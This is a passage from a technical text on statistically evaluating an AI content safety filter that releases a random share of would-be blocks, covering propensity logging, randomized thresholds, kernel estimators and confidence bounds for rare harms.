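Manapat's system logs the score, the release probability, the actual decision, and the decision the filter would normally have made. A safety filter also needs to log the classifier version, the release rule in force, and the case as the classifier saw it. This includes a copy of the account's history rather than a pointer to it, because the history may have changed by the time anyone reads the log.

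Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such errors distort estimates, using a day of data from the news site MSN. They introduced faults into the part used for training and compared a policy's estimated performance there with its performance on the untouched remainder. With correct data, the two figures agreed to within 5%. Replacing the browsing history in 20% of the rows made them differ by a factor of 1.2. Overriding 10% of the actions, so that the logged probabilities no longer matched the logged actions, made them differ by a factor of 3.

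A safety filter with an allowlist could easily produce the second fault. Suppose the allowlist passes 50 exchanges in the band because they come from trusted customers, and the log records them as random releases with a probability of 0.01. Their true release probability was 1, so each should count once. The estimator instead counts each one 100 times, so the 50 exchanges count as 5,000, and a single harmful one adds 100 to the estimated harm.

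The code for the random draw can also contain mistakes. The code on Manapat's slides blocks a payment when the draw falls below the release probability, when it should release it. If Stripe had run that code, it would have blocked every payment scored below 50 and released nearly all of those scored 100. Manapat describes the rule correctly in the talk itself. An operator can catch such mistakes by comparing the logged probabilities with how often the filter released exchanges. Of 10,000 exchanges with a logged release probability of 0.01, the filter should have released about 100, and a count below 70 or above 130 almost certainly means there is an error.

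The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. Manapat warns that the rows must be independent, and payments often aren't, because a fraudster whose card is declined tries again. If a safety filter makes a new 1% draw for every attempt, someone who sends the same blocked request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. Manapat's solution is to release or block a whole payment session together. Agarwal and colleagues seed their random number generator with each event's identifier, which lets them reproduce any decision later. A safety filter could seed its generator with the conversation or account identifier, so that every retry would get the same draw.

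When nobody reports a harm, the operator learns of it only if a reviewer looks at the case, so the probability of review is a second propensity. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for checking content quality, which is closer to a safety filter than Stripe's is. Most of the items it passes automatically never get a label, but reviewers audit some of them, each with a logged probability $q$. To estimate the share of bad items that it passed, the system weights each audited item by $1/q$. An operator who combines random release with random review has to multiply the two probabilities. If the filter releases 1% of would-be blocks and reviewers read half of those, each reviewed case represents 200 would-be blocks.

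Netflix logs its probabilities in this way for the artwork and video previews it shows to members. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*. It sends a small fraction of traffic to a policy that chooses among the candidates at random with known probabilities, and records the exact probability each time. In their experience, this matters most for making offline estimates track live results. When they compared two new models for choosing previews with the existing one, the inverse-propensity estimates showed gains of 0.332% and 0.380%, and a five-week A/B test showed gains of 0.187% and 0.193%.

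Both methods ranked the models in the same order, but the online results are so close that the matching order is weak evidence. The effect sizes aren't comparable either, because the A/B test measured streaming and the offline estimate used a different reward. The two methods agreed less closely for artwork, where one model had an estimated gain of 2.2% on one of five formats but no significant effect on the overall online metric. Netflix can also choose artwork at random with little risk, since the worst outcome is an unappealing picture.

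### Propensities reconstructed afterwards

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that technology firms don't routinely log the probabilities, because calculating them takes a lot of computation for a large catalogue and many systems draw an item without working out its probability. Neither problem applies to a safety filter with random releases, because it chooses between two actions with a probability that the operator set. Logging that probability adds one number per row.

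If the column is missing, an analyst can try to estimate the probabilities from the rest of the log. Dudík and colleagues show that if the filter released cases with probability $e$ and the analyst divides by $\hat{e}$, the estimated harm is on average $e/\hat{e}$ times the true harm. Suppose the true release probability in the running example was 1%. An analyst who puts it at 2% will estimate 50 harmful exchanges on average instead of 100, and one who puts it at 0.5% will estimate 200. A longer log doesn't correct this. An error of half a percentage point would hardly matter if the true probability were 50%, but safety filters release cases so rarely that it can double the estimate.

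The estimate can also be biased if the releases weren't random. Suppose staff released 100 of the 10,000 exchanges in the band after users appealed. An analyst might estimate the release probability at 1%. But if the staff were good at spotting danger and released only 0.1% of harmful exchanges, the inverse-propensity estimate would average 10 harmful exchanges instead of 100. A more detailed model of the staff's decisions would help only if the log recorded what they had looked at.

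Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to reconstruct propensities for a health coach built on a language model. Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its replies. To compare rules for when it should use tools such as web search, the researchers fitted classifiers to predict its choices of tool and reply style, and used the predicted probabilities as propensities. The probabilities for tools differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, and those for style by 5. Each weight has the product of the two probabilities as its denominator, so errors in either affect it.

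A rule of always using a tool scored best, at 0.304, but its 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlapped the interval for never using one. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is too small for firm statistical conclusions. The interval comes from resampling the recorded sessions, so it doesn't account for systematic error in the propensities. Propensity errors of 16 points would also make the method useless for a safety filter that releases one case in 100.

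Reconstruction is more reliable when the operator can rerun the original system. Athey and colleagues point out that providers keep many old versions of their language models available for a time, so a researcher can send the stored input to the same version repeatedly and see how often it gives each kind of answer. The same approach could work for a filter that uses a language model whose verdicts sometimes vary between runs on the same input. If the model releases a case 1% of the time, 1,000 reruns will produce about 10 releases, give or take three, so that case's weight could easily be off by a third.

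## Randomized thresholds and kernel-smoothed estimates

Instead of releasing a fixed share of would-be blocks, an operator can draw the threshold itself at random for each case. Suppose the filter in the running example adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to its usual threshold of 0.80, and releases every case that scores below the result. A case with score $s$ then gets through with probability

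$$e(s)=P(T>s)=1-\Phi\Big(\frac{s-0.80}{0.02}\Big)$$

where $T$ is the drawn threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Score | Release probability | One divided by that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.994 | 1.01 |
| 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.82 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.0062 | 161 |
| 0.88 | 0.00003 | 32,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.0000003 | 3.5 million |

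If the 10,000 exchanges in the band are spread evenly over scores from 0.80 to 0.90, this filter releases about 800 of them, including 8 of the 100 harmful ones. If another 40,000 are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, it blocks about 3,200 that it previously released, because the threshold drawn for each is at or below its score. Nearly all of those are harmless. In practice, the filter won't release exchanges with very high scores. It would release a malware request scored 0.97 only if the threshold drawn were more than 8.5 standard deviations above the mean.

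The logged action is now a number from a continuous range. An analyst can use that number or only the resulting decision to release or block, and the choice greatly affects how much they can learn from the log. Most methods for continuous actions come from advertising, pricing and medicine, where the number itself often affects the outcome.

### Random reserves at Bing

Bing's advertising system gives each candidate ad a score, roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. An ad appears above the search results only if its score reaches a minimum, called the reserve. A reserve works like a safety filter's threshold, except that high scores get through. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how many ads, clicks and dollars each page would have produced if Bing had multiplied all the reserves by a constant factor.

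For each page, the system drew a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and multiplied the reserves by

$$m=\rho\,e^{-\sigma^2/2+\sigma\varepsilon}$$

The multiplier follows a log-normal distribution with mean $\rho$, and $\sigma$ controls its spread. With $\rho=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the reserves were unchanged on average, and 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment collected 22 million result pages in five weeks.

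To estimate the results under another mean $\rho^*$ and spread $\sigma^*$, Bottou and colleagues weighted each page by

$$w_i=\frac{p(m_i;\rho^*,\sigma^*)}{p(m_i;\rho,\sigma)}$$

where $p$ is the density of the multiplier. This is the usual importance weight, with densities in place of probabilities. For a target with reserves 18% lower and the same spread, a page that drew a multiplier of 0.6 counts about 2.2 times, and a page that drew 1.2 counts about half.

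They checked the estimates against live traffic. A second group of pages, equal in size, ran over the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower, and its measured results closely matched the estimates. A third group ran without randomization to measure the effect of the noise. The noise slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

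Few methods of this kind are tested directly on live traffic, so the match is valuable evidence. But a reduction of 18% is only about two thirds of a standard deviation from the center of the noise. For our filter, that is equivalent to moving the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.813, whereas 0.90 is five standard deviations away. The Bing estimates became much more uncertain when the target was outside the range the noise covered. Even inside that range, revenue was harder to estimate than clicks, because a few very competitive queries have high prices. Harm that gets past a safety filter is likely to be at least as concentrated in a few cases.

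The same pages can be used to answer other questions. Changing $\sigma^*$ shows how much a different amount of noise would hurt performance, which helps in planning the next experiment. The multiplier can also depend on the query, since a search for "car insurance" has more advertising value than one for a term in philosophy. A filter's operator could likewise evaluate thresholds that differ between groups of users.

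### From a random target to a fixed one

The Bing estimates apply to a system that keeps randomizing around its new setting. An operator usually wants to evaluate a fixed threshold, such as 0.90, but a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero. The density ratio therefore has no finite value at the target and is zero everywhere else.

One solution is to extrapolate from two noisy targets. Let $Y_\nu(\rho)$ be the average outcome when the multiplier has mean $\rho$ and variance $\nu$. If the outcome changes smoothly with the setting, then

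$$Y_\nu(\rho)\approx Y_0(\rho)+\frac{\nu}{2}\,Y_0''(\rho)$$

Doubling the variance doubles the error term, so Bottou and colleagues cancel it by taking $Y_0(\rho)\approx 2Y_\nu(\rho)-Y_{2\nu}(\rho)$. Both terms on the right are for randomized targets, so we can estimate them using the weights.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, use logged actions near the target instead. Their main application is the dose of the blood thinner warfarin, where very few patients in a dataset will have received exactly the dose that a new rule recommends, but many will have received a similar one. For a filter with target threshold $t^*$, their estimator is

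$$\hat v(t^*)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\Big(\frac{t^*-T_i}{h}\Big)\frac{y_i}{q(T_i)}$$

Here $T_i$ is the threshold drawn for case $i$, $q$ is the density of the draws, and $y_i$ is 1 if the filter released the case and harm followed. The kernel $K$ is a symmetric function with a total area of 1 that gives most or all of its weight to draws near the target. The simplest is the boxcar kernel, which equals 1/2 for draws within a distance $h$ of the target and 0 for all others. The bandwidth $h$ sets how close a draw has to be. (Kallus and Zhou also give self-normalized and doubly robust versions.)

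The estimate is no longer unbiased, since it mixes in outcomes from other thresholds. If $V(t)$ is the true average outcome at setting $t$, the bias and variance are approximately

$$\text{Bias}\approx\frac{\kappa_2}{2}\,h^2\,V''(t^*),\qquad \text{Variance}\approx\frac{R}{nh}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[y^2\mid t^*]}{q(t^*)}$$

where $\kappa_2=\int u^2K(u)\,du$ and $R=\int K(u)^2\,du$ depend only on the kernel. For the boxcar they are 1/3 and 1/2. A wider bandwidth brings in more draws and reduces the variance, but the bias grows with its square. The variance is also inversely proportional to the density at the target, so an estimate for a rarely drawn threshold is noisy at any reasonable bandwidth.

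The total squared error has the form $Ah^4+B/(nh)$. It is smallest when $h^5=B/(4An)$, so the best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$ and halves when there is 32 times as much data. At that bandwidth the typical error falls as $n^{-2/5}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the ordinary inverse-propensity estimator. Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many rows, compared with four times as many for the inverse-propensity estimator.

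When the target is near the end of the possible range, part of the kernel falls outside that range. With a target of 0.99 and a bandwidth of 0.02, the boxcar covers 0.97 to 1.01. No threshold exceeds 1, so a quarter of the boxcar's area is empty and the estimate is about a quarter too low. Kallus and Zhou correct this by dividing by the share of the kernel's area that lies inside the range, here 0.75. The remaining draws still lie mostly below the target, so errors from the two sides no longer cancel, and the bias shrinks in proportion to $h$ instead of $h^2$.

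*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) removes the smoothing bias by evaluating a policy that picks its action at random from within $h$ of the intended one. With a boxcar kernel and a bandwidth of 0.02, the estimate for 0.90 is then unbiased for a filter that draws its threshold uniformly between 0.88 and 0.92, with no assumption about smoothness. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes kernel smoothing as evaluating a fixed rule with Gaussian noise added. An operator who plans to keep randomizing the threshold after the change can use the estimate as it is. For anyone else, the bias formula shows how far the noisy filter's expected result is from the fixed filter's.

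### Smoothness when every outcome is a jump

Kernel estimators assume that similar actions have similar outcomes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Jump Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Continuous Treatment Settings*, point out that this assumption fails in pricing, where demand can jump when the price falls low enough for a new group of customers to start buying. A filter appears to be an even worse case, because no individual outcome changes smoothly with the threshold. For a harmful exchange scored 0.85, the harm is 0 at thresholds up to 0.85 and 1 at all higher thresholds.

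The jumps occur at different thresholds for different cases, though, and the estimator needs only the average over cases. At threshold $t$ that average is $H(t)$, the harm let through. Averaging the estimator over the random draws cancels the density $q$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v(t^*)]=\int\frac{1}{h}K\Big(\frac{t^*-t}{h}\Big)H(t)\,dt=\int K(u)\,H(t^*-hu)\,du$$

Next, expand $H$ around the target:

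$$H(t^*-hu)\approx H(t^*)-hu\,H'(t^*)+\frac{h^2u^2}{2}H''(t^*)$$

The middle term disappears because the kernel is symmetric. Since $H(t)=\int_0^t r(s)f(s)\,ds$, its first derivative is $r(t)f(t)$, the density of harmful cases at score $t$. The bias is therefore

$$\text{Bias}\approx\frac{\kappa_2}{2}\,h^2\,\frac{d}{dt}\big[r(t)f(t)\big]_{t=t^*}$$

If harmful cases are equally common on both sides of the target, the bias is zero. If they become more common as the score rises, the estimate is too high. The formula fails if many cases share exactly the same score, because $H$ then has a jump of its own at that score. This might happen when the classifier is a language model that tends to answer in round numbers such as 0.9.

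In the running example, suppose the number of harmful exchanges per 0.01 of score rises steadily from 5 at 0.80 to 15 at 0.90, and keeps rising at the same rate above the band. The band still holds 100 of them. A boxcar kernel with a bandwidth of 0.02 would overestimate the harm at 0.90 by less than one exchange, and even a bandwidth of 0.10 would overestimate it by only about 17.

The main obstacle is that few draws land near the target threshold. Of 10 million thresholds drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02 around 0.80, about 317 fall within 0.02 of the 0.90 target, and only about three exceed 0.90. One exchange in 100,000 is harmful and falls in the band, so the chance that at least one such exchange gets a draw near the target is about one in 300.

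The estimator also adds noise from exchanges that the threshold change doesn't affect. A harmful exchange scored 0.30 gets through at any threshold the filter is likely to draw, but the kernel gives it a weight of zero if the threshold drawn was 0.80, about 3,700 if it was 0.88, and about 336,000 if it was 0.90. These weights are right on average, but a single low-scoring harmful exchange with an unusual draw could dominate the estimate. The analyst can leave out low scores and estimate only the harm in the band, but the 317 draws contain almost no cases with scores in that range.

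### Weighting by the decision

Someone reading a search page doesn't know which reserve the system used. Two reserves that produce the same ads in the same places lead to the same clicks, so Bottou and colleagues repeated their Bing analysis with weights based on the ads shown. For each page, they worked out the range of multipliers, from $m_i^{\min}$ to $m_i^{\max}$, that would have produced the ads that the user saw. They then compared the probability of that whole range under the two distributions:

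$$w_i=\frac{\Psi(m_i^{\max};\rho^*,\sigma^*)-\Psi(m_i^{\min};\rho^*,\sigma^*)}{\Psi(m_i^{\max};\rho,\sigma)-\Psi(m_i^{\min};\rho,\sigma)}$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the multiplier. On a page with no eligible ads, every multiplier gives the same result and the weight is 1. The new weights made the estimates reliable over a much wider range of reserves, with no additional data.

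For a filter that only releases or blocks, the calculation is simpler still. A released case with score $s$ would have passed at any threshold above $s$, so the range runs from $s$ upwards. Under the logging policy, its probability is $P(T>s)$. Under a fixed target of 0.90, it is 1 if $s$ is below 0.90 and 0 otherwise. The weight is therefore

$$w_i=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{s_i<0.90\}}{P(T>s_i)}$$

This is the ordinary inverse-propensity estimator, with a release probability that falls as the score rises. It has no kernel or bandwidth, and therefore no smoothing bias. The harmful exchange scored 0.30 now has a weight of 1 whatever threshold it drew. A released exchange scored 0.85 has a weight of 161, even if its threshold was 0.851, far from the target. Unlike a kernel estimate, this estimate of harm never falls as the threshold loosens, because a looser threshold only adds non-negative terms to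 the sum.

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, prove a general version of this result. They weight by an observed feature of the action, such as the genre of a recommended film, instead of by the action itself. The estimate is unbiased if the action affects the outcome only through that feature and the logging policy could produce every value of the feature that the target policy could, even if it could never have chosen the action itself. In their example with three actions, the target policy chooses one action a fifth of the time and the logging policy never chooses it, yet every feature value can occur under both policies. When ordinary weights also exist, the feature weights never give a higher variance.

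In our filter, the action is the exact threshold and the feature is the decision. We know how thresholds lead to decisions, so we don't have to estimate that relationship. In recommendation, the useful features are less obvious. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Chandak, Liu and Lee, 2025) learns them from the log, choosing the ones that minimize the estimator's error.

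The same reasoning applies to a filter that reads a response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The threshold then affects how much text the user sees, so the weight has to depend on the stopping point. Suppose the score goes from 0.60 to 0.83 to 0.95 as a response gets longer. Any threshold above 0.83 and up to 0.95 would stop it at the third point. Our noisy filter draws such a threshold with a probability of about 0.067, so a response stopped there has a weight of about 15 for a target threshold of 0.90.

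### When the setting itself matters

Weighting by the decision fails when the setting affects the outcome other than through the decision. At Bing, the reserve also affected how much advertisers paid per click, so Bottou and colleagues had to base the weights on the prices of the clicked ads as well as the ads shown to estimate revenue. Leaving an important feature out of the weights biases the estimate. Saito and Joachims show that the bias is small if the setting has little direct effect, if the remaining features nearly determine the setting, or if the two policies are similar.

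A kernel is still needed when the setting is the strength of an intervention. For example, an operator might suspend an account after a flagged request and draw the length of the suspension at random. A 20-hour suspension may have a different effect from a 24-hour one, because the length affects the user's response directly rather than through a simpler decision. To evaluate a fixed 24-hour suspension, the operator has to use outcomes from suspensions of similar lengths and decide how similar those lengths must be.

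Analysts can't choose the bandwidth by cross-validation (checking predictions against held-out data), as they would in ordinary prediction problems, because measuring the error would require knowing the target policy's true value. Kallus and Zhou instead plug estimates of the unknown quantities into the formula for the best bandwidth, which requires estimating a second derivative from noisy data.

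Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy's method for choosing a bandwidth, from *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020), needs only variance estimates. It starts with the narrowest bandwidth, which has the least bias and the widest confidence interval, and tries wider ones for as long as all the intervals so far share at least one point. When they no longer do, the disagreement must come from bias, so the method picks the previous bandwidth. Suppose bandwidths of 1, 4 and 12 hours give intervals of 1 to 9, 4 to 8, and 10 to 12 harms per 1,000 suspensions. The method picks 4 hours, because the third interval doesn't overlap the first two. Su and colleagues prove that the method's error is at most a constant multiple of the best available error bound. In simulations that varied the smoothness, the policies and the amount of data, it did better overall than any of seven fixed bandwidths.

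These simulations use a simplified version of the method that bases the intervals on the standard deviation in the data. That would be dangerous for rare harms, because when a bandwidth captures no harm, the standard deviation is zero and so is the width of the interval. The theoretical bound doesn't shrink to zero in this way.

A single bandwidth may also be wrong for part of the range. Cai and colleagues simulate an outcome that is flat for actions below 0.5 and curves upwards above it, with 300 observations per run. Raising the bandwidth from 0.4 to 1 reduced the error on the flat part from 0.50 to 0.40 but increased it on the curved part from 0.16 to 1.09. Their method, which divides the range into segments of different lengths and treats the outcome as constant within each, had errors of 0.31 on the flat part and 0.09 on the curved part. It can also handle an abrupt change in the outcome,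 such as when users behave differently once a suspension lasts past the end of a working day.

Guha and Pathak (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments*, tested kernel estimators on three payment policies for online auctions, in work connected with the travel company Expedia. The estimators' percentage errors were about 20% lower than those of methods that sorted payments into bins. For two policies that the company also compared in an A/B test, the estimates matched the direction of the differences. But Guha and Pathak tuned the estimators on data from earlier A/B tests. A safety operator could do the same for mild interventions, but is unlikely to have test results for settings considered too risky to try.

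If the outcome can only move in one direction as the setting increases, an analyst can avoid choosing a bandwidth. In *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve*, Doss (2025) tests each candidate value for the outcome at a given setting by fitting the best one-directional curve twice, once freely and once forced through that value. The confidence interval contains the values that don't make the fit significantly worse. Doss applies this method to nurse staffing and hospital performance. It may also suit suspension lengths if longer suspensions never increase harm, but that assumption could fail if a frustrated user opens a new account.

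In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) use a kernel to smooth over similar cases instead of similar actions, to stabilize the weights. Their estimator mostly did better than the standard weighted one when the propensities were estimated, and about equally well when they were exact. An operator who draws thresholds from a known distribution has exact propensities, so the method offers little here.

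### How far the noise reaches

Weighting by the decision uses the log far better than the kernel does, but the operator still needs released cases. With exchanges spread evenly over the band, the noisy threshold and a uniform release probability of 1% would release these numbers on average:

| Score | Exchanges | Released by the noisy threshold | Released at a uniform 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.82 | 2,000 | 631 | 20 |
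| 0.82 to 0.85 | 3,000 | 163 | 30 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5,000 | 4 | 50 |

If one exchange in 100 is harmful throughout the band, the noisy threshold reveals about six harms below 0.82, where the uniform rule would most likely reveal none. The noisy threshold is therefore a good design for an operator considering a small change, but a poor one for a move to 0.90, because only about four exchanges represent half the band.

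Doubling or tripling the noise would help. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an exchange scored just under 0.90 would have a 2.3% chance of release. But the malware request that scored 0.97 would get through about once in 3,000 attempts, and the filter would block more than twice as many exchanges that scored below 0.80.

An operator can check coverage before looking at outcomes. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026), a paper on financial decisions, calculates the probability that the logged action falls in an interval around the target and flags a problem if that probability is below a chosen tolerance. For thresholds between 0.88 and 0.92, it is about 3 in 100,000. An analyst who weights by the decision should instead check the lowest release probability in the band, which is about 3 in 10 million. Zenati and colleagues include a similar step in their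 protocol for advertising data, discarding estimates whose importance weights look unreliable.

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, distinguish structural failures of overlap, where the logging policy could never produce the required action, from practical ones, where it could but almost never does. A fixed threshold causes a structural failure. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a noisy threshold formally satisfies overlap at every score, and the estimator for 0.90 is unbiased in theory, but most logs would contain no harmful exchange from the upper half of the band.

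Koo and colleagues treat both kinds alike. They estimate the outcome where the data are adequate and bound it elsewhere, using an explicit limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the operator trusts the log up to a score of 0.85, counts 50 harmful exchanges in the band up to that point, and estimates a harm rate of 0.01 there. If the rate can change by at most 0.002 for each 0.01 of score, it is between 0 and 0.02 at 0.90. The 5,000 exchanges in the upper half of the band then include between 25 and 75 harmful ones, which puts the total for the whole band between 75 and 125. Without the limit, that total could be anywhere from 50 to 5,050.

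These bounds ignore the sampling error in the lower half. The log also can't confirm the limit on the rate of change, so an operator should try several values for it. When Koo and colleagues did this with data on pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, even modest variation outside the well-covered region undermined the protective associations that standard methods had suggested.

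## Variance and false certainty when harmful cases are rare

With a uniform release probability of 1%, the inverse-propensity estimate for a threshold of 0.90 is right on average, but the estimate from any single log can be far off. The error depends on how many harmful exchanges the filter happens to release, and the millions of harmless rows barely affect it.

### The variance of the estimated harm

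Treat the cases in the log as fixed, so that only the random releases vary. The estimated number of harmful cases in the band is

$$\widehat{N}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{band}}\frac{A_i\,y_i}{e_i}$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the filter released case $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the case does harm when released, and $e_i$ is its release probability. A harmless case adds nothing whether or not the filter releases it. A harmful case adds $1/e_i$ with probability $e_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has the variance

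$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{A_i}{e_i}\Big)=\frac{e_i(1-e_i)}{e_i^2}=\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}$$

If the draws are independent, these variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{N})=\sum_{i\ \text{harmful}}\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}$$

The number of rows in the log doesn't appear in this formula. In the running example, each of the 100 harmful exchanges contributes 0.99/0.01 = 99 to the variance, for a total of 9,900 and a standard error of 99.5. The typical error is therefore almost as large as the true value, which is 100.

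| Harmful exchanges released | Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.18 |
| 3 or more | 300 or more | 0.08 |

The operator could reduce the standard error to 10 by raising the release probability to $e=0.5$. Each harmful exchange would then contribute 1 to the variance, for a total of 100. However, the filter would have to release half of the exchanges in the band, including about 50 harmful ones.

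The alternative is to keep the release probability at 1% and collect a longer log. With $N$ harmful cases in the band, the relative error is $\sqrt{99/N}$, which falls to 10% when $N$ is 9,900. That takes a log 99 times as long, or 990 million exchanges, and the filter would release about 99 harmful ones. If $m$ is the expected number of harmful releases, the relative error is $\sqrt{(1-e)/m}$. At low release probabilities this is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the error is about 32% with ten harmful releases and about 10% with a hundred.

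The same log measures the benefit of a looser threshold much more precisely than the harm. The 9,900 harmless exchanges in the band have a combined variance of 9,900 × 99, so the standard error for wrongful blocks avoided is about 990, or 10%. The operator can reduce this error to 1% by subtracting the estimated number of harmful exchanges from the known total of 10,000. A report giving both figures may therefore include a reliable estimate of the benefit and an estimate of the harm that is mostly chance.

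Unequal release probabilities make the problem harder to see. Under the noisy threshold with a standard deviation of 0.02, a harmful exchange scored 0.85 contributes about 160 to the variance, and one scored just under 0.90 contributes about 3.5 million. If the 100 harmful exchanges are spread evenly over the band, the standard error is about 3,700. Hardly any log would reveal this. Only about one in 25 would contain a harmful release from the upper half of the band, and in the others the estimate and its sample variance would both come from the lower half alone. (Clipping the largest weights would reduce the true variance, at the cost of bias.)

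The formula also assumes a separate random draw for each case. If the 100 harmful exchanges came from ten accounts with ten attempts each, and each account had one draw shared by all its attempts, the standard error would rise to about 315.

### When no harmful case gets through

In 37% of logs, the filter releases no harmful exchange from the band and the estimate is zero. The usual confidence intervals then have zero width, which gives false certainty. A normal interval extends 1.96 sample standard errors to either side of the estimate, and the standard error is zero because every weighted outcome in the band is zero. A bootstrap interval comes from resampling the log's rows and recalculating the estimate each time. None of those rows is a harmful release, so every resampled estimate is also zero.

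Both intervals contain the true value of 100 in almost every log with at least one harmful release, and in none of the others. Their actual coverage in the running example is therefore about 63%, instead of the nominal 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports a milder version of this problem in simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Coverage is worst when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1, as a 1% harm rate is, but the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to either end.

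An exact bound is easy to calculate when no harmful case gets through. If the band holds $N$ harmful exchanges, the filter releases none of them with probability $0.99^N$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $N$ for which this probability is still at least 5%:

$$0.99^N\ge 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\le\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298$$

The log that gave an estimate of zero is thus compatible with about 300 harmful exchanges, three times the true number. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the bound is roughly $3/e$ for any small release probability $e$. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from emergency medicine to use it, or exact binomial intervals, for complications that haven't yet occurred in a trial.

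Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. Kaur also shows that a clean result becomes weaker evidence as harm gets rarer. With 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 0.77 times as likely to pass with no harmful responses as a model with half that rate, so a pass does little to distinguish them. For the filter, a log without harmful releases is 0.61 times as likely if the band holds 100 harmful exchanges as if it holds 50.

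Reanalyzing the same rows can't remove this uncertainty. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning under safety limits, proves that a valid bound based on the sample variance must have a positive width even when that variance is zero. The proof compares two distributions that can produce the same constant sample, only one of which is safe. With $n$ independent observations and a permitted error of $\delta$, a sample without harm can't rule out any harm rate below $1-\delta^{1/n}$. For 100 releases and an error of 5%, this limit is 2.95%, or 295 exchanges in the band.

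### Intervals that stay open

Several methods avoid a zero-width interval, but their results differ widely. The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds on the number of harmful exchanges in the band, for a log in which the filter released 100 exchanges from that band.

| Method | No harmful release | One harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 264 |
| Bootstrap | 0 | 300 |
| Empirical likelihood | 134 | 360 |
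| Exact | 298 | 472 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 861 | 1,232 |

The last row uses a bound from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. For $n$ independent values $Z_i$ between 0 and 1 with mean $\bar{Z}$ and sample variance $V$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\bar{Z}+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

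The final term remains even when the sample variance is zero. Weighted harm in the running example ranges from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, so the analyst multiplies the bound by 100, then by the number of cases to turn it into a count. The final term becomes about $100\times 7\ln(40)/3=861$. The bound is valid but almost three times as high as the exact one, because it has to hold for any distribution in that range. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives an upper bound of more than 12,000 harmful exchanges, which exceeds the 10,000 exchanges in the band.

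Large weights can make such bounds useless. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested several on 100,000 simulated runs of a simple control problem. They estimated a quantity between 0 and 1 at 0.191. The largest weighted outcome in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and Maurer and Pontil's gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues then capped the weighted outcomes at a chosen limit and got a lower bound of 0.154.

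Their cap works because they wanted a lower bound on reward. Capping large values can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the original. An operator worried about harm needs an upper bound on harm, and capping could hide the cases that matter.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a technique called mirroring to get upper bounds. For a filter, this means weighting the harmless releases to get a lower bound on the number of harmless cases, then subtracting that bound from the total. The result is valid, but the estimate uses about 100 harmless releases, each counted 100 times, instead of one or two harmful ones, and the standard error rises from about 100 to about 1,000. When the release probability is uniform, the exact bound is simpler and much tighter.

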